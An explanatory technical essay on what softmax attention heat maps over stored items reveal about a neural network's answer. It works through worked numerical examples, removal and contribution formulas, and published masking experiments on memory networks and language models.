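# Contribution heat maps in neural retrieval networks: what softmax weights over stored items explain and where they mislead

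## What is a neural retrieval network, and how is its heat map made?

A neural retrieval network is a neural network that produces its answer from a store of items, such as the sentences of a story, passages from a document collection, patches of an image or past examples with known outcomes. It compares a query with every item, turns the comparisons into shares that add up to one, and averages the items' contents, weighted by those shares. The memory networks of the mid-2010s and the attention layers in today's large language models work this way.

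A heat map colours each item by its share, so the heavily weighted parts of the story or image are bright and the rest are dark. How well the map shows which items produced the answer depends on what the shares represent in the network's computation.

### One read, step by step

Each item has two representations. Its key is the vector the network matches it by, and its value is the vector (sometimes a single number) that it supplies once matched. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, compare this to a book with an index. The index helps a reader find a subject but contains nothing about its meaning, which is in the text on the page. The query is a third vector, of the same length as the keys. A read then takes four steps:

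1. **Scores.** The network takes the inner product of the query with each key, s_i = q · k_i. The better the two vectors line up, the higher the score.
2. **Softmax.** It exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total, which gives the weights: α_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j).
3. **Weighted sum.** It multiplies each value by its weight and adds up: y = Σ α_i v_i.
4. **Readout.** The rest of the network turns y into the final answer, such as a word or a move in a game.

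Only differences between scores matter in the second step, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the weights. Every item with a finite score gets a weight above zero. A network could instead return the value of the single best match. Gershman and colleagues note that this is ideal when there is no noise, but that a small disturbance can cause a large retrieval error. Softmax is less sensitive to small disturbances, but it always returns a blend of the stored values.

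For example, suppose three items have scores of ln 6, ln 3 and 0, their values are single numbers, and the readout passes on their weighted sum unchanged. The exponentials of the scores are 6, 3 and 1, which add up to 10.

| Item | Score | Weight α_i | Value v_i | Contribution α_i v_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ln 6 | 0.6 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | ln 3 | 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1 | −10 | −1 |
| Total | | 1 | | 3.5 |

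The network's answer is 3.5. No item holds that number.

### The end-to-end memory network

A good example is the end-to-end memory network, which Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues introduced in *End-To-End Memory Networks* (2015). They tested it on bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of synthetic question about very short stories with a vocabulary of 177 words. In one story, John goes to the bedroom and then to the bathroom while other people move around, and the question is where John is.

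Here the items are the sentences. One learned matrix turns each sentence into a key m_i, a second turns it into a value c_i, and a third turns the question into a query u. In the simplest version, a sentence's vector is the sum of its words' vectors. The network also adds a learned vector for the sentence's position in the story to both key and value, because otherwise it could not distinguish John's latest move from an earlier one. The weights p_i and the weighted sum o are computed as above. A final matrix W gives every word in the vocabulary a score, W(o + u), and another softmax turns those scores into probabilities.

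"End-to-end" means that training adjusts all the matrices together, using only questions and correct answers. The network's predecessor also needed labels marking which sentences supported each answer. Without those labels, any preference for the right sentences has to come from training on the answers, which is a large part of why people found the weights interesting.

The readout receives o + u. Because W is linear, its scores are the sum of Wo, which comes from the memory, and Wu, which comes from the question without passing through the memory. A heat map over the stored items can at best divide Wo among them, so it can't show the effect of Wu. For example, a question that begins with "where" can raise the scores of place names through Wu, whatever the story contains.

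The network can also read more than once. After each read, or "hop", it adds the retrieved vector to the query, u^(k+1) = u^k + o^k, and uses the result as the next query. With 1,000 training problems per task and joint training on all tasks, Sukhbaatar and colleagues report that the mean error falls from 25.8% with one hop to 15.6% with two and 13.3% with three. On questions that need two supporting facts, the error falls from 62% with one hop to 14% with three.

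Each hop produces its own map, so one answer can have several. For "Where is John?", the first hop gives 0.60 to the sentence about the bathroom and 0.37 to the older one about the bedroom, and the second hop gives them 0.98 and 0.02. For "Where is the milk?", the first two hops give "John took the milk there" weights of 0.88 and 1.00, and the third puts all its weight on "John moved to the hallway". The answer is "hallway". Someone who saw only the last map would miss the milk sentence, which has no weight there but presumably led the network to John.

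With three hops, the readout's scores are W(u¹ + o¹ + o² + o³), so what each hop retrieves reaches the readout directly. But o¹ is also part of the queries for the second and third hops, so it helps set their weights. The milk sentence can therefore matter both through what it adds to the final sum and through how it changes the weights in later hops. Multiplying its weights by its values measures only what it adds to the sum.

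### The same read in attention layers and Hopfield networks

An attention layer in a transformer, the design behind current language models, performs the same read with tokens (words or pieces of words) as the items. Each token supplies a query, a key and a value. The layer divides the scores by the square root of the number of dimensions in each key before applying the softmax. Each layer runs many of these reads in parallel, called "heads", and the layers run one after another, so a language model has a heat map for every head in every layer.

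Hopfield networks come from the study of associative memory, where the task is to recover a stored pattern from a damaged copy. In the classical version, the keys and values are the same. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) showed that the update rule of a modern, continuous Hopfield network becomes transformer attention with an added value matrix and the right scaling constant. In *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025) then trained a single attention layer to clean up a noisy vector, given clean samples from the same source. The trained layer performed one step of the Hopfield update, which gave better estimates than recovering any one of the samples exactly. In a case like this, the right answer is a blend of the samples, and it would be a mistake to look for a single item it came from.

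### Weight, contribution and dependence

In the example with three items, a map of weights needs only one colour, in strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the third item is barely visible. Contributions can be negative, so a map of them needs two colours. The contributions of 3 and 1.5 appear in one colour and −1 in the other. This map shows that only the third item lowers the answer, and that its contribution is two-thirds the size of the second item's, although its weight is only a third as large.

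The two maps can differ much more than this. If we change the values to 0, 0 and 35, the weights and the answer stay the same, but the whole 3.5 now comes from the faintest item on the weight map. The opposite happens, mildly, in the network of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, who padded short stories with a null symbol whose vector they fixed at zero. Leaving aside the position vectors, an empty slot has a score of 0, which gives it some weight, and a value of zero, so it adds nothing.

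When the values are vectors, so are the contributions, and each must be reduced to a number before it can be mapped. One option is its length, which *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed because weights alone leave out the vectors they multiply. Another is how far it extends in the direction of the layer's total output, the measure that Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) define in *Contribution Weights*. A third is its effect on one chosen output score. In the memory network, sentence i adds p_i (w · c_i) to the score for "bathroom", where w is that word's row of W. These measures need not agree, so a contribution map should be labeled with the one it uses. The choice between weights and contributions also matters in practice. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model, Cunningham and Muça Cirone show heads whose weight maps are bright at the first token of the text but whose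 contribution maps show almost nothing there.

Neither kind of map directly shows dependence, which is how the answer would change if an item were removed or altered. Contribution differs from dependence because when an item is removed, the softmax redistributes its weight among the remaining items, so the answer does not simply lose that item's term. Weight and contribution describe the computation that took place, so the only general way to find dependence is to run the computation again with the item removed or altered.

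People usually look at a heat map to learn what the model's output depends on, and the map can mislead them about this. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately represent how the model reached its output. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with the highlights than without, because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, yet the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system decides.

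Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input mattered, which needs testing. By 2020 they could cite several papers that doubted the faithfulness of attention maps. They thought that strict faithfulness was probably impossible to achieve and that researchers should measure degrees of it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 doctoral thesis, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers assess it through proxies that rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results.

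Sukhbaatar and colleagues printed the memory network's weights beside the dataset's labels for the supporting sentences, and in their examples the two largely match. Jacovi and Goldberg would not count this as evidence of faithfulness, since the labels record what a person would need to know to answer the question. That seems slightly too strict here, because training never used the labels, and the match would be an odd coincidence if the weights played no part in the answers. But the match does not show how much any one sentence contributed to an answer.

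### Two early uses

*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent for Atari video games built around this kind of read. The agent turns each frame into a grid of 27 by 20 cells, each with a key and a value. A recurrent network, which carries a state from one moment to the next, produces four queries from its state before the current frame. Each query produces one map over the grid and one weighted sum, the "answer vector". The queries also go straight to the readout, much as the question does in the memory network, but they contain nothing about the current frame. The frame can therefore influence the next action only through the answer vectors, which makes the maps more informative than they would be in a network with other routes from screen to action.

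The maps suggested the agent's strategies when laid over the game. In Ms. Pacman, the bright region followed paths the player might take. In Space Invaders, bright spots appeared on either side of the ship, and the agent dodged when a bullet crossed one of them. Mott and colleagues called these spots tripwires. The bright cell is often empty, and the useful information is that nothing is there yet.

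Mott and colleagues warned that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making", and tested them in several ways. In one test, they set every weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero and rescaled the rest. Performance held up on the four games they tried, so the agent could do without the dim regions, but the test does not show whether it needed each of the bright ones. In another, they pasted an extra fish into the picture in Seaquest, at a time and place where none ever appeared in training. The agent's attention went to the fish, and the agent moved towards it and fired. The pasted fish did not die because it was only an image, so the agent turned back and fired again. The agent's action changed when the screen changed, which is evidence of dependence, but this is one demonstration in one game.

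The second case is about beliefs. Sally puts the milk in the pantry and leaves, Anne moves it to the fridge, and the question is where Sally will look for it. In *How Can Memory-Augmented Neural Networks Pass a False-Belief Task?*, Grant, Nematzadeh and Griffiths (2017) found that the end-to-end memory network did well only when its training stories closely resembled the test. They then built a version with a separate memory for each character and charted how it distributed its weight across the memories. Such a chart is appealing because a network that handles beliefs properly should draw on Sally's memory to answer a question about Sally.

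Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018) followed this up in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, diagnosing the network's errors mostly by changing the stories and the memory size. Their best memory network scored 100% when each story contained a single episode and 82.38% when several episodes shared the memory. Inserting occasional irrelevant sentences at test time cut the 100% to 90.28%. On the hardest kind of question, accuracy was 5.1% with a memory of fifty sentences and 97.5% with a memory of ten. So the network's answers depended on sentences that had no bearing on the question. A weight map might have hinted at this, but it took these changes to establish it.

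Large language models now answer many such questions correctly, and Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how some of them do it. They also used interventions, copying internal states from a run on one story into a run on another. They found that Llama-3-70B tags the characters, objects and drinks in a story by order of appearance. One read fetches the tag of the right drink, and a second read uses that tag to fetch the drink itself. Copying the state at the last token in the middle layers changed the answer from coffee to beer, the drink in the position that the copied tag pointed to, even though beer was not the correct answer to either story. Copying it in later layers changed the answer to tea, the correct answer to the other story. Both reads go back to the same word, so a map of weights would highlight that word twice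 without showing that the model had fetched two different things.

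## What does an item's weight say about how much the answer depends on it?

For a single read, we can use some short algebra to work out how much the answer depends on an item, without running the network again. This requires that the network encode the items independently, so that changing one item leaves the query and every other key and value unchanged. The memory network's first hop meets this condition, but the deeper layers of a language model don't, because each token's key and value there already carry information from other tokens.

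In the earlier example with three items, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the values are 5, 5 and −10, and the answer is y = 3.5. How much the answer depends on item 3 could mean at least three things: how far y moves if the item's value changes, if its score changes, or if the item is removed.

### Three ways to change an item

The value is the easy case. The weights come from the query and the keys, so changing v_i has no effect on them, and y moves by α_i times the change:

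∂y/∂v_i = α_i

If the values are vectors, the derivative of y with respect to v_i is α_i times the identity matrix, so a change in any coordinate of v_i changes the same coordinate of y by α_i times as much. This holds for changes of any size, so the weight here measures exactly how much y depends on v_i.

The score takes one more step, because raising one item's weight lowers all the others. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, write it out. When s_i rises, the item's own weight grows at the rate α_i(1 − α_i), and every other weight α_j shrinks at the rate α_i α_j. Multiplying these rates by the values and adding up gives

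∂y/∂s_i = α_i(v_i − y)

A higher score pulls y towards the item's value, and the pull is stronger the further away that value is.

For removal, Goel, Park and colleagues (2025), in *CAOTE*, prove the formula in two steps. Taking item i out of the store takes exp(s_i) out of the softmax total, so every remaining weight grows by the factor 1/(1 − α_i). The new answer, which we can call y₋ᵢ, is therefore (y − α_i v_i)/(1 − α_i), and rearranging gives

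y − y₋ᵢ = α_i(v_i − y₋ᵢ) = α_i/(1 − α_i) × (v_i − y)

Without item 1, for example, the other two items have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the answer is 1.25. So including item 1 adds 2.25 to the answer.

| Item | Value | Weight (= change in y per unit of value) | Change in y per unit of score | y − y₋ᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 3 | −10 | 0.1 | −1.35 | −1.5 |

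The items rank differently in each column. Item 3 is last by weight, first by sensitivity to its score and second by the effect of removal. Removing it changes the answer more than twice as much as removing item 2, although it has only a third of item 2's weight.

Still, the weight α_i is a factor in all three formulas, so every kind of dependence in the table approaches zero as α_i does. This is the main argument for using weight maps. In the formulas for scores and removal, though, the weight multiplies a distance between the item's value and an average, and the map doesn't show this distance.

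The score derivative is (1 − α_i) times the removal effect. The two are nearly equal for an item with a small weight. For an item with a weight of 0.99, the derivative is a hundredth of the removal effect, because raising the item's score can barely increase its weight. A heat map drawn from score derivatives can therefore show almost no contribution from the item that determines the answer.

These disagreements also appear in trained models. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analysed a text classifier with one attention layer and a linear readout. They derived the explanations that gradients and LIME would give for it. LIME deletes random words and fits a linear model to the results. Neither explanation matches the attention weights. In their sentiment analysis example, the weights rank "popular" as the most important word, and none of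 the other methods does. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME are more useful than the weights. I would put more emphasis on sign than on the disagreement. The methods measure different kinds of dependence, so they ought to differ, but softmax weights are always positive and so can't show that a word counted against the verdict.

Training gives some reason to expect weight to move towards useful items over many steps, which the algebra alone does not guarantee. Agarwal and colleagues apply the score formula to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. As *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) summarises their result, a score rises only if the item's value is more useful than the current weighted average.

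But this pressure can favor one item over another that is equally useful. Items 1 and 2 both hold 5, so they are equally useful, yet the push on each score is proportional to the item's current weight, so the item that starts with the larger weight gets the larger push. In a real network the scores come from shared matrices, which complicates this, but a ratio of 0.6 to 0.3 between interchangeable items could reflect little more than a difference in their starting weights.

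### What a small weight guarantees

The removal formula leads to a simple bound. The answer without item i is a weighted average of the other values, so it can't be further from v_i than the furthest of them is. If no two values are more than D apart, then

|y − y₋ᵢ| ≤ α_i D

In the example, D is 15, so the bounds are 9, 4.5 and 1.5. Item 3 reaches its bound because all the other values are at the far end of the range. Items 1 and 2 fall far below theirs. No tighter bound is possible without more information about the values. *EntmaxKV* (2026) shows that two items with opposite values of equal length are enough to reach it.

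A large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect. If an item's value equals the average of the rest, removing it changes nothing, even if its weight is 0.99. So, given a reasonable D, the dark regions of a map show which items have little effect, but the bright regions only show which items could have a large one.

This bound affects what counts as evidence that attention weights are faithful. *CVTA* (2026), a paper on forecasting from irregular time series, tested its attention weights by masking the three least attended variables for each prediction and rescaling the rest. The error hardly changed, which the paper treats as part of the evidence that the weights are faithful. But if the masked weights were small and the values not too far apart, the bound predicts that result regardless of how the network produced the weights. The paper also masked the three most attended variables, which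 is a better test because unfaithful weights are more likely to fail it.

The guarantee also covers groups of items, but only in terms of their total weight. Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues (2025) show in *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* that dropping a set of items with total weight τ moves the output by exactly τ times the distance between the average of the dropped values and the average of the kept ones. They were studying models that skip low-scoring items to save computation, but the identity holds for any set.

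Items with tiny weights can together hold a surprisingly large share of the total. If 9,000 items have a weight of 0.0001 each, the map looks dark almost everywhere, but the dark part holds 90% of the weight. Tzachristas and colleagues calculate how large a gap in scores would rule this out. With 10,000 items, each of the top 32 must score about 15 higher than every other item to guarantee that the items below the gap together hold no more than a ten-thousandth of the weight. Each top item then has over three million times the weight of any item below the gap.

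Another bound uses the spread of the values rather than the two extremes. For a single item, it is √(α_i/(1 − α_i)) times the weighted standard deviation of the values around y. In the example, the standard deviation is 4.5, and the bounds are 5.5, 2.9 and 1.5. The bounds for items 1 and 2 are much tighter than those based on the extremes, though still well above the true effects.

Work on saving memory gives some evidence of how much the missing distance matters in practice. A language model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, and when memory is short, the software has to discard some of them. Many methods discard the tokens with the lowest weights. Goel and colleagues used the removal formula instead. Adding it to H2O, which ranks tokens by accumulated weight, improved results by more than 30% on LongBench, a set of tasks with long inputs. It also improved two other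 methods.

Go and Park (2026), in *PeekKV*, and Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, use the same formula and pass the result through the layer's output matrix, which measures the change that the rest of the model receives. Bilal and colleagues found, however, that the formula was only a minor refinement in their own system and that most of their gain came from better queries. With a cache budget of 128 tokens, their average LongBench score rose from 35.87 when they scored tokens with queries from the prompt to 39.81 when they used queries from a short trial continuation. A language model issues new queries for every token it writes, and an item with a low weight for one query can have a high weight for the next, so using weights from the wrong query can mislead more than leaving out the values does.

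### Zeroing a term and removing an item

An item's contribution, α_i v_i, is how much y would fall if that term were set to zero and the other weights stayed the same, no longer summing to one. Removing the item also rescales the other weights. *SpargeAttention2* (2026) separates these two effects, and its formula gives the following for the example.

| Item | Own term α_i v_i | Effect of rescaling the others | y − y₋ᵢ | Own term after adding 10 to every value |
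|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −0.75 | 2.25 | 9 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.86 | 0.64 | 4.5 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

Zeroing makes item 2 look more important than item 3, but removal reverses the order. The two measures agree only when the remaining items average to zero.

The last column shows a more serious problem with zeroing. Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, point out that adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to the output, so subtracting it from the output restores the original function. If we add 10 to all three values and have the readout subtract 10, the network gives the same answer as before to every query. The removal effects also stay the same, because they depend only on differences between values. But the contributions change from 3, 1.5 and −1 to 9, 4.5 and 0, and item 3 vanishes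 from the map. Two networks that behave identically can therefore have different contribution maps, depending on the constant offset that training happened to give their values.

An item whose value is zero adds nothing to the output, but it still takes weight from every other item. If it has half the weight, removing it doubles the output. Schlegel and colleagues similarly observe that adding a key changes the softmax total by a definite amount, however small its value is. This matters for attention sinks, which have large weights but add little to the output.

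Contributions do have the advantage of adding up to the answer, whereas the removal effects add up to 1.39, which has no particular meaning.

Experimenters use both zeroing and removal, so it helps to know which one a result rests on. In *Warranted Attention*, Yu and Ha (2026) zeroed terms without rescaling in five trained models, whose tasks ranged from forecasting the place of the next event to choosing supporting passages for a question. For each prediction, they zeroed every possible combination of the five items with the highest weights and averaged how much each item helped or hurt. The rank correlation between an item's weight and its helpfulness was close to zero, between −0.083 and 0.094. The item with the highest weight made the prediction worse in 43.5% to 54.4% of cases, depending on the model.

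This result is striking, but it measures only how much an item helps the network reach the correct answer. An item that leads the network to a wrong answer has a strong effect but a negative helpfulness score. Looking only at the top five items also narrows the range of weights, which tends to lower a correlation. I take the experiment as good evidence that a bright item need not be helpful, but as much weaker evidence about how much it affects the answer.

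### Copies and substitutes

Storing a second copy of item 1 makes the exponentials of the scores 6, 6, 3 and 1, which add up to 16. Each copy then has a weight of 0.375, and the answer rises to 4.06. Removing one copy brings it back to 3.5, a change of 0.56. Removing both brings it down to 1.25, a change of 2.81. Anyone who tests the copies one at a time will conclude that neither matters much, although together they matter more than item 1 did on its own.

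The contrast grows with more copies. With ten copies of item 1, the copies together have 94% of the weight and the answer is 4.77. Removing one copy changes the answer by 0.02. Removing item 3 changes it by 0.23, about ten times as much, even though item 3's weight is now only 0.016, a sixth of each copy's.

A weight map splits the credit among the copies, so each looks fainter than the original did, while a removal test gives almost no credit to any of them. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that attention-based maps of text spread importance over repeated passages and look stable without isolating anything that the answer needs.

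*Cited but Unused* (2026) explains that when several sources contain the same fact, or the model already knows it, the answer survives the removal of any one source, even if the model used that source. In six language models, the drop after removing a passage was a poor guide to where a claim had come from, scoring 0.541 to 0.667 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Redundancy can also distort the data that researchers test maps on. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines a procedure that masks each element of a page in turn, picks the one whose masking lowers the answer's probability most, and discards ambiguous questions. The procedure kept 78 of 115 questions whose fact appeared once on the page, but only 11 of 30 whose fact had a copy. A test set built this way would contain too few of the cases where masking misleads.

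The remedy for exact copies is to pool them. *CAR* (2026), on models that read images and text together, writes each weight as the group's share times the item's share within the group. For each of the two copies of item 1, this is 0.75 × 0.5. The removal formula then treats the group as one item and gives 0.75 × (5 − 1.25) = 2.81, the effect of removing both copies.

Knowing which items to pool is harder. Items can substitute for each other without looking alike, because only their values need to be similar. Items 1 and 2 in the original example have different keys but the same value. Removing them separately changes the answer by 2.25 and 0.64, but removing both leaves only item 3 and changes the answer by 13.5. Single removals can't reveal this because their effects don't add up to the effect of removing both. So when removing an item has no effect, the network could do without it given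 everything else in the store, but may still have used it.

### Edits and steep readouts

The bound on removing an item doesn't limit how much rewriting it can change the answer. *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention* (2026) splits the effect of an edit into the change in the values, under the old weights, and the change in the weights, applied to the new values. The map of old weights covers only the change in values, and even then a large enough edit to an item with a small weight can change the answer substantially. If an item has a weight of 0.01, adding 1,000 to its value moves the answer by 10.

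The change in weights is the greater worry. Suppose an edit to item 3's key raises its score from 0 to 4.39. Its exponential rises from 1 to about 81, and its weight rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The answer falls by 12, from 3.5 to −8.5, whereas removing the item moves the answer by only 1.5. Extrapolating from the score derivative of −1.35 gives a change of about 6, because the derivative describes only small steps. A faint item's weight has the most room to grow, and as it grows, y can move almost all the way to the item's value.

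Even an ordinary edit to an item with little weight can change the answer. Suppose a story contains the sentence "Mary went to the garden" and the question is where John is. The memory network should give this sentence very little weight, and removing it should change nothing. But replacing "Mary" with "John" may well determine the answer. In one sense, the original answer did depend on the sentence being about someone other than John. The tripwires in Space Invaders are similar, except that the agent gave the empty cells a high weight.

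The other gap is between y and the final answer. So far the readout has passed y on unchanged, but most networks turn it into a choice. Suppose the readout gives "yes" when y is above 3 and "no" otherwise. Removing item 2 lowers y by only 0.64, to 2.86, which changes the answer from "yes" to "no". Removing item 3 raises y by 1.5, more than twice as much, so the answer remains "yes". If y is close enough to the threshold, removing an item with a weight of 0.001 can change the answer.

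Ruiz Williams (2026), in *Attention-Mass Condensation for Sparse Decoding*, gives a condition under which removing an item can't change the top answer. Let γ be the gap between the two highest output scores. The top answer stays the same if no score moves by more than δ and 2δ is less than γ. If the readout changes each score by at most κ times the change in y, removing item i can't change the top answer as long as 2κα_i D < γ. Ruiz Williams notes that κ is hard to determine in a real transformer, so the condition is more useful for understanding the problem than for checking a particular map.

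He also restricted a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to 97 positions per read: the first token, the latest 64, and two earlier blocks of 16 that best matched the query. In the three layers he measured, these positions held between 89% and 95% of the weight. The restricted model recalled a fact planted in a long text on 8 of 45 prompts, compared with 27 when every position was available. The measurements of weight and recall come from separate tests, and errors could build up across many layers, so we can't attribute the failure to a steep readout alone. But the result is a clear warning against treating low-weight positions as irrelevant, even when together they hold only about a tenth of the weight.

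### Conditions for a faithful reading

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a stated set of interventions and a tolerance. An attribution is faithful if its scores predict the effects of those interventions to within the tolerance, and if training prepared the model for inputs altered in that way. This seems right to me, because a weight map can be a good guide to removal and a terrible guide to edits. For a map of one read, we can take a dark item to be one whose removal would hardly have changed the answer if:

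1. Removing the item leaves the query and the other keys and values alone. Even the memory network needs care here. Deleting a sentence and closing the gap would give some of the others new position vectors, so the experimenter has to leave the slot in place and exclude it from the softmax.
2. The item has no other route to the answer, such as a later hop, another head or a direct connection to the readout.
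3. The values lie within a known distance D of each other, and α_i D is small compared with a change that would matter. For a group of dark items, the total weight takes the place of α_i.
4. The readout doesn't magnify the remaining change enough to alter the answer.
5. The network can cope with a missing item, ideally because it trained on stores of different sizes.

The answer depends on a bright item only if the item's value differs from the average of the other items' values, y₋ᵢ, which rules out copies and close substitutes, and the readout responds to that difference. The weights contain no information about either condition. Anyone who also has the stored values can check the first with little extra computation, by colouring each item by α_i(v_i − y₋ᵢ) instead of α_i.

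## How do the stored values change what an item contributes?

When values are single numbers, an item can only push the answer up or down. Most networks store vectors, which can also point in different directions, so items with equal weights, such as four items at 0.25 each, can affect the output very differently.

| Item | Value v_i | Term α_i v_i |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (8, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 0) | (1, 0) |
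| 3 | (−4, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 4) | (0, 1) |
| Total | | (2, 1) |

A weight map gives all four items the same colour. But item 1 adds twice as much as item 2, because its value is twice as long. Items 2 and 3 cancel, so setting both of their terms to zero would leave the output unchanged. Item 4 is the only one that affects the second coordinate. A contribution map turns each term into a single number, and the way it does this determines which of these facts it can show.

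### Measuring length

The simplest measure of an item's contribution is the length of its term in the weighted sum, α_i‖v_i‖, which *Attention is Not Only a Weight* uses. Here v_i is the value after multiplication by the head's output matrix, which is the form the rest of the model receives. The length is the distance the head's output would move if the term were set to zero.

In BERT, a language model from 2018, the lengths of the values within a head typically varied by about 22% around their mean, and the variation followed a pattern. Weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69 for the separator token that marks the end of a passage, so the two largely offset each other, but only −0.06 for ordinary words. Rare words also had longer values than common ones (a rank correlation of 0.75), while the weights had almost no relation to word frequency. BERT therefore reduced the contribution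 of common words through their values, which a weight map can't show.

The same paper tested both measures on a German-to-English translation model. It paired each English word with the German word that had the largest weight or the longest term, then compared the pairs with a reference alignment. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with lengths. This tests only plausibility, because the reference records only which words correspond in meaning.

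*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) set one item's value to zero in every head of a layer, left the queries, keys and weights unchanged, and measured how much the whole layer's output changed direction, instead of calculating the effect within a head. Each test sentence had one word that determined the correct form of another. In "Jeffrey has not passed these museums", for example, "museums" requires "these" rather than "this". BERT chose the correct form 96% of the time, so it presumably used such words.

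Raw weights were worse than random scores at picking out the deciding words. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector helped considerably, and zeroing the value vectors did better still. But one extension of the length measure, which included the layer's normalisation and the residual connection around its attention heads, made it look as if BERT ignored the deciding words. A word's apparent importance can therefore depend on where in the layer the measurement stops.

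### Adding direction

A term's length doesn't show whether other terms cancel it. In the table above, the terms of items 2, 3 and 4 all have a length of 1, but two of them cancel and the third doesn't. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, also pointed out that a few coordinates in these models take very large values, which dominate the length because computing it squares each coordinate. They instead measured how close each term is to the output, using the sum of absolute differences between coordinates. A closer term gets a higher score, and a term gets zero if it is further from the output than the output is from the origin.

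Cunningham and Muça Cirone object that closeness doesn't distinguish an item that supports the output from one that opposes it, and that the distances don't add up to anything meaningful. Their contribution weights measure how far each term extends in the direction of the output y, as a fraction of y's own length:

c_i = (y · α_i v_i) / ‖y‖² = α_i × (‖v_i‖ / ‖y‖) × cos(y, v_i)

The cosine is 1 when the value points the same way as the output, 0 when it is at right angles and −1 when it points the opposite way. The terms add up to y, so the products y · α_i v_i add up to y · y, or ‖y‖², and the contribution weights add up to one. Unlike softmax weights, they can be negative, and some can exceed one. In a layer with several heads, y can be the layer's total output. The contribution weights then add up to one over all heads and items, so a head with a small output has a faint heat map, even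 though its softmax weights still add up to one.

Suppose three items have weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

| Item | Weight α_i | Value v_i | Term α_i v_i | Length of term | Contribution weight c_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.4 | (−2, 0) | (−0.8, 0) | 0.8 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0.1 | (0, 10) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.96 |
| Total | 1 | | (0.2, 1) | | 1 |

Items 1 and 2 have 90% of the weight between them, but their weighted values mostly cancel, so the output points almost entirely along item 3's value. The lengths of the weighted values make the three items look about equally important. Ferrando and colleagues' distance measure attributes the whole output to item 3 and none of it to the other two, although one of them supports the output and the other opposes it.

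The output can depend heavily on an item with a small contribution weight. Removing item 1 and rescaling the other weights changes y from (0.2, 1) to (−1.6, 2), a move of 2.06. Removing item 2 moves y by 1.61, and removing item 3 moves it by 1.00. In this example, removal ranks the items in the same order as the raw weights. Contribution weights describe an output in which item 2 offsets item 1. Without item 1, nothing offsets item 2, and the first coordinate of y turns negative. A contribution map can therefore make two large, opposing items look unimportant.

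### The masking experiments

Direction seems to matter a lot in trained models. Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured how well each factor predicts the contribution weights in Llama-3.1-8B. For tokens after the first, the softmax weight alone explains 45% of the variance, compared with 58% when it is multiplied by length and 83% when it is multiplied by the cosine. The cosines average about 0.01, so a value is nearly as likely to point against its layer's output as with it.

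These figures show that a map of lengths corrects much less of the error in a weight map than a map that includes direction does. They can't show that contribution weights are the right measure, because those weights are by definition the product of all three factors. Contribution maps are also more concentrated than maps of softmax weights. Leaving out the first token, their average entropy is 2.27, against 2.61 for softmax weights, which is roughly the difference between spreading credit evenly over 10 tokens and over 14.

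To find out whether contribution weights identify the tokens that a model needs, Cunningham and Muça Cirone masked tokens in four language models: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. The main test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They compared four measures:

1. the softmax weight;
2. the weight multiplied by the length of the value;
3. the same product divided by the length of the layer's output;
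4. the size of the contribution weight, ignoring its sign.

For each layer and head, they averaged a token's score over all later positions in the text. They then set the values of the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring tokens to zero, layer by layer, and recorded the change in perplexity, which rises as the model's predictions of the text get worse. If a measure is good, perplexity should rise a lot when the top tokens' values are zeroed (comprehensiveness) and only a little when the bottom tokens' values are zeroed (sufficiency).

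Contribution weights did best in all four models at every removal rate. Softmax weights did worst, and multiplying them by length helped. Dividing by the length of the output added a little more, and including direction brought the largest gain. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone also masked low-ranked tokens during tests of knowledge and reading comprehension. They could mask more tokens before accuracy fell when they chose them by contribution weight. They plot these results as curves, which show the order of the measures more clearly than the size of the gaps.

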